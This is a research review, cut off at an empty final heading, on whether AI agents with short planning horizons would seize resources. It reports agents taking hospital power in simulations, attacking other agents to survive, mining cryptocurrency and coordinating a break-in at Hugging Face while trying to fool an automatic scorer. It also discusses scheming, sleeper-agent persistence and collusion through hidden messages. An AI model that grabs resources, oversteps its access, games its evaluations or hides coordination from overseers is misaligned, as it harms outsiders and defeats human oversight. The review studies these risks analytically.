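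Basing approval on a plan's actual results can undo the method. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to it. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final score and credits each step that led to it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. If the score were the amount of compute the agent ended up with, this overseer would reward every step of a long plan to seize compute.

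People can't judge every step of a large training run. At one minute per step, a million steps would take one person roughly eight years of full-time work, so developers would probably train another model to approve steps. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that estimated whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

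Heath's experiment is too small to show whether a learned overseer is safe. The run with the learned overseer lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his settings had only one run each. He notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent more competent or teach it to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

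### How much useful work needs a long horizon?

If systems with short planning horizons can do most of what people want, developers lose little by keeping horizons short. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that such systems can. They compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one that AI runs entirely. They think AI would make a large difference in engineering but a much smaller one in the chief executive's job.

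They reason that the world is harder to predict further into the future. A better weather model helps a lot with tomorrow's forecast but hardly at all with the weather on a particular day next year. Extra intelligence should therefore help less with long-term strategy than with short-term tasks. As support, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above.

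The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI. Companies may choose chief executives for qualities that the army didn't test, such as persuasiveness or experience, and we can infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range. The point about prediction is stronger, but it applies less to an agent that can change the future it is trying to predict. For example, an AI that controls a power supply can decide who will have electricity next month, so it doesn't need to forecast it.

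Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI systems to pursue long-term goals. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a task, and every step risks a dead end, its chance of learning anything useful shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, an agent gets through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. They expected powerful systems to learn mainly from short-term objectives, and noted that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. By 2025, Farquhar and colleagues were describing multi-step reinforcement learning as increasingly common for systems built on language models.

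One of their examples, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work, anticipates the MONA experiment. The programmer could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They call this worry unfounded if training rewards each task separately. The experiment supports that claim, since the MONA agent did not learn to write easy tests. The agent trained on the combined reward did learn to write them, even though its training episodes were only two steps long.

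Two commenters objected to the essay. One replied that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so it isn't enough for such strategies to be rare. The other thought the essay had reversed which occupations plan further ahead. Scientists may pursue a plan for decades, as with the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Richard Hamilton outlined and Grigori Perelman completed. Many companies plan for the next quarter, and many politicians for the next election. If this is right, long-term planning might be valuable in the technical work that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best.

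Their definition of "short-term" is also a problem. It includes designing a bridge and writing a piece of software, because people can evaluate the finished product without waiting years. They reserve "long-term" for goals on the scale of taking over the world. But designing a bridge can take months, and stealing compute may be worth the effort within an afternoon. Their argument may therefore be a reason to expect fewer AIs that plan to take over the world, but it doesn't rule out AIs that take other people's processors to finish a job.

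Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis is that in several important fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If it is true, a company that uses only short-term systems will lose to its competitors. Customers clearly want to hand over long tasks, such as the retirement portfolios and five-year growth plans that Carlsmith mentions. MONA shows one way to train an agent for such tasks without making it care about the distant future. But patience may still help, though Elliott Thornley's theorems suggest that it also makes an agent willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

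Training on final results is also easier for a developer to automate, because a computer can check whether a program passed its tests or a trading account made money over the year. MONA needs a judgement about every step, and the resulting agent may miss strategies that competitors' agents find. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this disadvantage on long commercial tasks. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to try better monitoring first.

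## How training on short tasks can produce longer-term aims

An AI trained only on ten-minute tasks can still develop aims that extend beyond ten minutes, because training rewards what a system does, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Users, developers or other copies of the system can also join its short tasks into long ones.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The other, which he calls the "incentivized episode", is the period over which training can directly punish a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because later events can't affect the training. It may be much shorter, but developers don't shorten it just by calling each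 conversation an episode. For example, language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, but their training usually also rewards computation that helps with later pieces.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect coins within the ten minutes may behave identically to one whose goal is to collect as many as possible over all time, and earn the same reward. The two behave differently only when they can give up coins now to get more later, for instance by spending the ten minutes acquiring compute.

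Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might end up with the second kind of goal. Goals don't come with time limits by default, so a model that has five minutes for a maths problem may still want the problem solved after the time is up. A model may also measure time in clicks or pieces of text instead of minutes. If training allows 100 clicks per task, the model may learn to care about the next 100 clicks, which might take two minutes in training but a week in an office where it has to wait for replies. Finally, a model that starts with a jumble of impulses might reflect on what it "really" wants and settle on something long-term. Carlsmith puts less weight on this reason, since many people who reflect on their goals still choose short-term ones.

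In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) also expect goals learned in training to carry over to other tasks. Like Yudkowsky, they think a goal may be simpler without a time limit. They note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and that models trained on short algorithmic problems often solve longer ones. These results are good evidence that learned behaviour can carry over to new settings, but they don't show that a model trained on short tasks will come to care about outcomes further in the future.

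Ngo and colleagues add that many real tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce acquiring them until the system wants resources for their own sake. A short horizon would then give little protection, because getting more compute would satisfy the goal immediately.

The main counterargument is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the present reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter to the world, asking for its maths problem to be solved within the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately, by offering a model more coins later in exchange for fewer now and penalizing it if it accepts. This may work well on a model that doesn't know it is in training, but one that does might protect its goal by refusing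 the offer.

### Why a patient model might play along

Ngo and colleagues compare two models that understand their situation and share an unintended goal, but one plans over the short term and the other over the long term. Training rewards one action, but both models would rather take another. The short-term planner takes the action it prefers, so training modifies it until it takes the rewarded one. The long-term planner takes the rewarded action throughout training, which protects its goal from modification, and takes its preferred action afterward.

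How patient the second model must be depends on how much training is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its preferred action is worth 1 per step to it and the rewarded action 0. Taking the preferred action once during training brings 1 immediately, but training then changes the model's goal and it gets nothing more. With n steps of training left, playing along is better if

γⁿ/(1 − γ) > 1.

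With 100 training steps left, the discount factor γ must be above about 0.967, and with 1,000 steps left, it must be above about 0.995. A model that gives no weight to anything after training has no reason to cooperate with training.

This comparison explains how a long-term goal could survive training, but the patient model starts with that goal. Training might also create one, because a model that plays along for the sake of a distant aim can score better than one with a slightly wrong short-term aim. Carlsmith is unsure whether this could happen in practice. Training changes a network through many tiny adjustments, each of which would have to improve the reward, and making a model care about eleven minutes instead of ten probably wouldn't give it a reason to play along. He compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his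 family, in order to make him devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what many small changes can achieve are often wrong.

The experimental evidence covers only whether unwanted behaviour survives safety training, not whether it arises on its own. In work cited by Ngo and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, this behaviour often persisted through safety training.

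Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself, that he expected developers to use reinforcement learning over periods of "a week or a month at most". His default prediction is that a system trained this way will look for ways to get a high score by the end of that period. He finds it plausible that its aims would extend much further, but doesn't think the arguments show that this is likely.

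This seems a fair reading of the evidence, since the case for goals that outlast the episode rests on argument, and none of these works shows such a goal arising by itself. But Shah was discussing takeover, and an AI that takes someone else's processors can benefit well within a week.

### An outer loop that rewards investment

Experiments do show that a second layer of training can make a supposedly short-sighted learner invest in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depended on what it did now and what it had done one step earlier:

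| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so it is worthwhile for any agent with γ above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should ignore the next reward and always defect. Defecting is the desired result in this test because it shows that the agent is short-sighted.

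Agents with an ordinary learning algorithm almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still had γ = 0, but they now often cooperated, particularly when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer period than the learners do. If it compares learners every ten steps, one that invested at step nine has a higher reward at step ten. To test this, they replaced the copying with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward between updates. Cooperation then appeared only when updates were more than one step apart.

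The other explanation is that a learner that cooperates on one step probably also cooperated on the step before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. Population-based training could copy the cooperators for this reason alone, even when it compared learners after every step.

A further experiment found the same kind of effect without an outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here kept an average of past rewards for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gets a reward of 0.5 at first, then −0.5 at each further step. This lowers the average for defecting until cooperating has the higher average again. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when it was given a memory of a bad result from defecting and started in the state that follows cooperation. Without that start,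 it always learned to defect.

Their remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner invests, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. With context swapping, the Q-learning agents no longer cooperated most of the time, and cooperation under population-based training fell nearly to the ordinary level. The exceptions were small populations with very frequent replacement, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

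Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation. Recommending an article made users more interested in similar articles and affected whether they came back. The researchers scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks, so it could raise its score by predicting better or by making users more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on weaker systems would have missed it. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change, and Krueger and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment drift apart and the best recommendations differ between them.

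None of these learners competed for compute, but the same incentive could arise if an agent did a series of one-hour jobs on one cluster. Keeping extra processors at the end of a job would help with the next one. Ordinary training on each job separately probably wouldn't reinforce this, but selecting the copies of the agent with the best recent scores might. Resetting the cluster between jobs would remove the benefit.

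Outer loops can also be informal. Carlsmith mentions researchers who try several training methods and keep whichever works best. He expects this selection to be much weaker than the direct effect of training on a network. The experiments with very simple learners don't show how strong it would be in a large language model.

### Joining short tasks into a long project

Suppose an agent works in one-hour sessions and remembers nothing between them except what it writes in a file. Writing a good hand-off note takes five minutes of the current session and helps only the next one, so it has the same structure as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. If developers score each session separately and ignore the notes, training gives the agent no incentive to write good ones. If they score the finished project, training rewards good notes, but the incentivized episode is now as long as the project.

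Better memory can make a system much more capable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Both set-ups used the same model, so the difference is evidence of what memory adds to ability. It doesn't suggest that the model came to care about a more distant future.

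A long project also doesn't need workers who care about its outcome. In the payback calculation, an agent with a five-step horizon would decline a ten-step seizure. But a planner, which might be a person, a company or another AI, could divide the seizure into ten tasks and reward a different agent for finishing each one. Every agent would then do its part, and the planner would get the resource. Limiting each worker's horizon would therefore not limit the horizon of the whole system, although any worker might still refuse a task it could recognize as theft.

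Without a planner, the agents would need some other reason to work towards the same distant result. Ngo and colleagues suggest that copies of a model might collude, for instance when developers use one copy to supervise another, and that people would struggle to notice this if the copies acted very quickly or hid messages in their output. In their early example, which is harmless, language models cooperate as characters in a simulated social world. Memory and hand-offs can clearly extend a project, but it is only a conjecture that a group of short-sighted agents would develop a long-term aim nobody gave them.

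### Long assignments from users

Users can also ask for something that takes a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI used to rely largely on safety controls that judged one action at a time. It has added monitoring of the whole sequence because each step can look acceptable when the overall result isn't. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour closer to what users wanted for longer. Some bad behaviour on long tasks may therefore come from forgetting an instruction rather than from a long-term goal.

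AI models have quickly become able to do longer tasks, at least in software and research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that, since 2023, the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so the measurements soon reached the limit of what those tasks could test.

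Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, reports the later figures. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Values above 16 hours are unreliable because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long or longer. In June, METR said it couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

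*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer estimate, which puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning. METR's tests allow models to reason in writing, so the newer estimate doesn't mean that time horizons have fallen since May.

These figures all measure ability, not concern for the future. Ability still matters to the resource argument because a system that cares about next month can do little to affect it if its plans fail after an hour.

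Better training methods are also weakening an earlier reason to expect AI systems with short planning horizons. Barak and Edelman argued that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task would rarely succeed often enough to learn. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides each attempt at milestones and gives credit for progress between them, so that a failure at the end doesn't count against good early steps. On long simulated household tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a standard method. The share of attempts that the agent could learn from rose from 23.7% to 82.0%.

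*KLong* (2026) describes a different approach, which first trains a model on pieces of very long tasks and then uses reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. This bears more directly on planning horizons, because a longer time limit lets training reward actions for later results. If developers train a model on month-long tasks, it can learn to care about results up to a month away, even if its goals don't extend beyond the training episode. Carlsmith's concern about power-seeking begins at roughly that horizon.

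Developers may deliberately use short-term rewards to produce long-term planning. In Carlsmith's example, a company rewards a model immediately for actions that seem likely to increase profit over many years. The model might learn to pursue only the immediate reward. But if the company judges the actions well enough, the model that scores best might be one that aims at long-term profit. The same could happen with MONA, since its overseer also judges actions by their expected long-term value.

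People give AI systems longer tasks, and developers train for them. It is reasonable to argue that this will make the systems care about outcomes further in the future, but it has not been shown.

### Whether competition favours patience

AI systems that invest in their own growth might come to outnumber those that don't, even if nobody trains them to be patient. In a hypothetical example, two AI services start with the same amount of compute. One uses all of it for customers' work and delivers 100 units a month. The other uses a fifth of its compute to expand, so it delivers 80 units in the first month but grows by 5% a month.

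After three months, the first service has delivered 300 units and the second about 252. After a year, the totals are 1,200 and about 1,273. A customer would keep the first service if they compared the two after three months, but the second if they waited a year. Competition favours patience only if customers compare services late enough for the investment to pay off. Developers who replace their models every few months based on recent test scores might select for impatience.

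The second service doesn't need an AI with long-term aims either. Its owners could decide to buy more chips each month while the AI's aims covered only its current job. Competition could change the AI's own planning horizon only if long-term aims were a property of the model itself and its successors inherited them. Successors could inherit them if developers copied the most successful models or trained new ones on those models' behaviour.

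Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that models whose tendencies spread more effectively would become more common over time, and that long-term planning might be one of those tendencies. He considers this pressure weak enough to ignore when estimating whether training will produce a model that schemes for power. That seems right for a single training run. The effect could add up over many generations of models, but this is a conjecture, and it would depend on how often people replaced the models and what they compared when choosing replacements.

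## What AI agents have done when resources or scores were at stake

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave language models access to electricity that hospitals and homes needed, and several of the models took it repeatedly. The models were in roughly the position of an agent that cares only about the next 13 turns and already has enough energy to last them. Such an agent has no reason to take anyone else's energy.

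### Drawing on a hospital's power

The simulation puts four copies of the same model in a small world for 13 turns. Each copy uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. By the researchers' count, each copy needs 12.5 units to reach the end. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, which the rules allow, or 10 units from the city grid, which they forbid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it directly harms people, but it also makes survival the agent's primary goal.

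Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times at each of three levels of supply. Each agent started with 30, 15 or 10 units, and the battery held the same number as each agent. Only agents that started with 10 units needed more, and all four could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. The first three columns of figures show the average number of times per run that the four agents together drew on the grid.

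| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Agents surviving, start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
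| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Four copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 52 turns between them. When each started with 10 units, they spent more than two thirds of those turns taking power from the grid, and each took about 90 units when it needed only 2.5 more. When each started with 30 units, they already had more than twice what they needed but still drew on the grid about 25 times in total.

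A planning horizon of 13 turns doesn't explain seizing the extra power. The power had no use before the run ended, so the gain in the payback calculation would be zero.

Some of the agents seem to have misjudged what they needed. In one log, an agent with 13 units of power and 11 turns left decided it needed more power to survive. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't specify that a turn uses one unit, so the agent may have been building a safety margin, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps rechecking its count. The prompt's stated goal was also to survive "by maintaining your personal power", and some models may have treated a high power level as the goal itself. In that case a short horizon wouldn't restrain them, because every draw on the grid would satisfy the goal immediately.

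Scarcity had less effect than the choice of model. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly as supply fell, including Qwen 2.5 72B, whose draws rose from about 20 to 31. When Mohammadi and Yavari compared pairs of models at the same level of supply, about 84% differed significantly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B rarely used the grid, even when running out of power. Fewer than half of their agents survived with 10 units, because they failed to share the battery. For these models, being told that the grid was forbidden and harmful seems to have outweighed the goal of surviving. Such restraint doesn't depend on caring about later punishment, so it could work at any planning horizon.

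Mohammadi and Yavari also tested whether text about guilt would change the behavior of two of the worst-offending models. Whenever an agent drew on the grid, the software added a line to its next prompt describing a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. Agents that cooperated got a line about satisfaction. Among copies of Qwen 2.5 72B that started with 10 units, draws on the grid fell from 31.3 per run to 6.9. When the instructions only described these feelings in advance, draws fell to 20.8. Some of the agents told about the guilt in advance planned to steal first and make amends later.

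That plan resembles the behaviour of an agent that discounts a delayed penalty. It would fit the idea that penalties deter short-sighted agents better when they come quickly, but the other results fit less well. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with 10 units, the two methods worked about equally well (8.2 and 8.5 draws). With 30 units, describing the feelings in advance worked better for both models. The models may just have been doing what the text in their context suggested.

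### Two agents with nothing to gather

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt states these rules, including that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, but it doesn't tell the agent to survive or give it any other goal.

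In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, so each model may have had only six trials, in which case 83.3% means five out of six.

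An agent that stays still uses one unit of energy per step, so either agent could have lived for about 20 steps without fighting. Killing the other would have given it about 20 more steps. An agent with a horizon of ten steps would therefore gain nothing from the extra energy, and its only reason to attack would be that the other agent might attack first.

Both reasons appear in the agents' written thoughts. One agent concluded that an attack might be the only way to survive, then apologised to its victim in advance. Another wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it. The agents also didn't know that the area beyond their field of view held no energy, so they might have thought that living longer would give them a chance to find some. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents when the trial would end, so it's impossible to work out how far ahead the agents were planning.

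In longer simulations with plenty of energy, some agents behaved as if they had enough. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini gathered a good supply, reached the limit on reproduction and then mostly stayed where they were, while copies of GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini result is a small counterexample to Yudkowsky's expectation that a capable AI will always have a use for more energy, although the agents had little use for energy once they could no longer reproduce.

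In a further test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure and, in one version, warned them that the only route crossed a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time in both cases. Masumori and Ikegami describe all this as evidence of a survival instinct that models pick up from human writing. The models that always crossed the poison don't fit that description well, and even the ones that held back may have reasoned that they couldn't collect the treasure if they died.

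Only AI agents could die in these simulations, so the attacks are indirect evidence about what the same models would do to people.

### How much depends on the wording

Masumori and Ikegami repeated the two-agent test after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. If each version had six trials, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

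The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was playing a game. Role-play explains the change at least as well. A language model is trained on many stories in which starving people fight over the last of the food, and a prompt about two agents running out of energy can lead it to continue the prompt as one of those stories. Calling the situation a game can lead it to write a different kind of story, with less fighting.

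*Survival Games* (2025) describes a test in which two simulated people, who follow fixed rules, share about six days of scarce food with a robot controlled by a language model. One version of the prompt encourages the robot to keep everybody alive, and the other encourages it to put its own survival first, even at the others' expense. Each combination of model and prompt had three runs. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, the models were highly susceptible to this kind of prompting. But a robot that steals food after a prompt encourages it to put itself first may just be following instructions.

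Nobody is likely to tell a coding agent that its primary goal is to survive, and real opportunities to take electricity from a hospital aren't labeled as major ethical violations. Such a label could make models behave better by removing any doubt about the harm, or worse by presenting stealing as one of the moves in the game.

The behaviour could still be dangerous even if it were only role-play, because a model connected to real controls could cut off a hospital while playing a desperate survivor. Role-play does affect how far the results generalise, though. If a single sentence can prevent most of the attacks, the attack rate in one simulation is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

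### Experiments on shared stocks and on patience

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of how language models treat a shared resource. A group of agents repeatedly harvests a common stock that regrows, and each agent decides how much to take. Only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the stock, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to their success.

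An agent might overharvest because it doesn't care about next month, or because it fails to see how its harvest will affect next month's stock. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes a prompt that could help tell these apart. It gives the agents the largest amount that everyone can take without reducing next month's stock, but no reason to care about next month. An agent that harvests less after reading the prompt presumably cared already. An agent that harvests as much as before may not care, or it may expect the others to take too much whatever it does.

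More recent work has focused on the agents' rules and institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons, and other researchers have studied elected leaders and reputation. Better institutions might protect a resource without making any agent more patient, for instance by punishing overuse immediately.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines patience more directly. It estimates language models' values from the preferences they express, including how they discount delayed outcomes and how much they value power. Preferences about delayed outcomes are relevant to the resource argument, but a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of its planning horizon during a task. A model could consistently choose the larger, later reward when asked and still take the nearest idle processor when a job was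 going badly. To connect stated patience with behavior, researchers would have to test whether models that express more patience also take more from others.

Neither survival study varied the horizon while holding scarcity fixed. Mohammadi and Yavari always used 13 turns and changed only the supply, and Masumori and Ikegami gave no end date in the two-agent test. The donation game described earlier varied how much future payoffs counted, but its players decided whether to help each other, not whether to take scarce energy.

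The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. In the hospital simulation, an agent that starts with 10 units has 80% of what it needs. Researchers could keep that share fixed by giving agents about 4 units for a five-turn run and 40 for a fifty-turn run. If agents stole less often per turn in the short runs, this would be some evidence that a short horizon protects people, though not conclusive, because the total shortage would also be one unit instead of ten.

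A better experiment would also keep the length of the run fixed. Every agent would play fifty turns with the same supply, but the researchers would tell some agents that only the next five turns counted towards their score. They would need to repeat the test with several wordings, given how much one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The models in both survival studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might behave quite differently.

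### A coding agent and cryptocurrency

An AI agent called ROME, built for coding and similar work, reportedly diverted some of the compute meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system that trained it, which uses reinforcement learning. During training, the agent acts over many turns inside sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate its actions.

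If the report is accurate, the case involves a rival resource and looks like a textbook example of instrumental convergence. But a coin would help a coding agent only if the agent could spend it on something useful for its task before the episode ended, which seems unlikely for an agent confined to a sandbox.

The agent might therefore have had a goal that extended beyond the episode. Or it might have had no use for the money. Programs that mine cryptocurrency are common on hijacked servers, and an agent that has learned from a great deal of code might run one out of habit, without any plan for the proceeds. The difference matters for safety because shortening the agent's horizon might remove a plan to accumulate money but would not remove a habit. Evidence that the agent tried to keep the coins, move them or buy something with them would point towards a plan.

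### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to other companies' systems. But many of them found a way to exchange messages, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

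METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack that had already been on it for some hours, over 90% joined the attack.

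Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within a few hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the company concluded that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

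Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the full report, adds that some agents did want answers to particular tasks, and that others wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. In both explanations, the agents wanted a passing score.

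#### How the attack compares with the resource argument

A passing score is a limited goal, and the agents may have had no interest in it beyond the test. They still harmed an outside company because they expected the break-in to help before their runs ended. An agent with a bounded task can therefore harm outsiders if it has enough time and ability.

The agents' choice resembles the earlier condition for taking from other people, G − A > wL. Honest work on an impossible task could not earn a pass, so A, the value of the best harmless alternative, was close to zero. The agents seem to have given little weight, w, to Hugging Face's loss. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. In OpenAI's excerpts, one agent calls it "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to its goal. If agents could earn some credit for correctly reporting that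 a task was impossible, A would rise, and an attack would need a larger gain, G, to be worthwhile.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the argument about energy and compute less well, because information isn't a rival resource. When an agent copies a private dataset, the owner still has it. The security breach was serious, but the agents weren't trying to deprive Hugging Face of chips or electricity.

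The agents did use other people's compute along the way. One agent took control of a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and the group later worked from there. According to OpenAI, the agent had gone there to look for a solution to its task. Earlier, agents in training had sent so much traffic to one of OpenAI's internal servers that it stopped working. Anyone else who needed the server lost access to it, but this seems to have been a side effect of the agents' activity.

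The closest match with instrumental convergence is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and, without being told to, began to collect access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. But all the agents had similar goals, so the incident can't show that agents with very different goals would do the same.

These accounts show no sign that the agents saw people as rivals for energy. The agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR examined, their stated purpose was to trick the automatic scorer. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents assumed that a password had expired or a service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Their decision to wait is limited reassurance, because agents that didn't realise people had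 locked them out had no reason to treat those people as opponents.

#### Agents that worked for the group

The agents sometimes tried to affect what happened after their own runs ended. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, to learn something that would help the others. Others set up automatic messages to report on the scorer after they had submitted their work and stopped running. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to set up these messages.

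But many of these agents had little to lose. Recruiters on the board looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and pressured agents that believed the scorer would fail them anyway. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training in which agents were meant to work together. It lists the adoption of other agents' goals as one cause of the incident. An agent can adopt a goal like this from a message without having planned for the long term.

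The agents also used the board as shared memory. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. In this way, agents joined their separate tasks into a days-long project that nobody had asked for. The project was still short compared with the plans in most arguments about takeover, and most of it served the agents' existing aim of passing the test.

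#### How far the evidence goes

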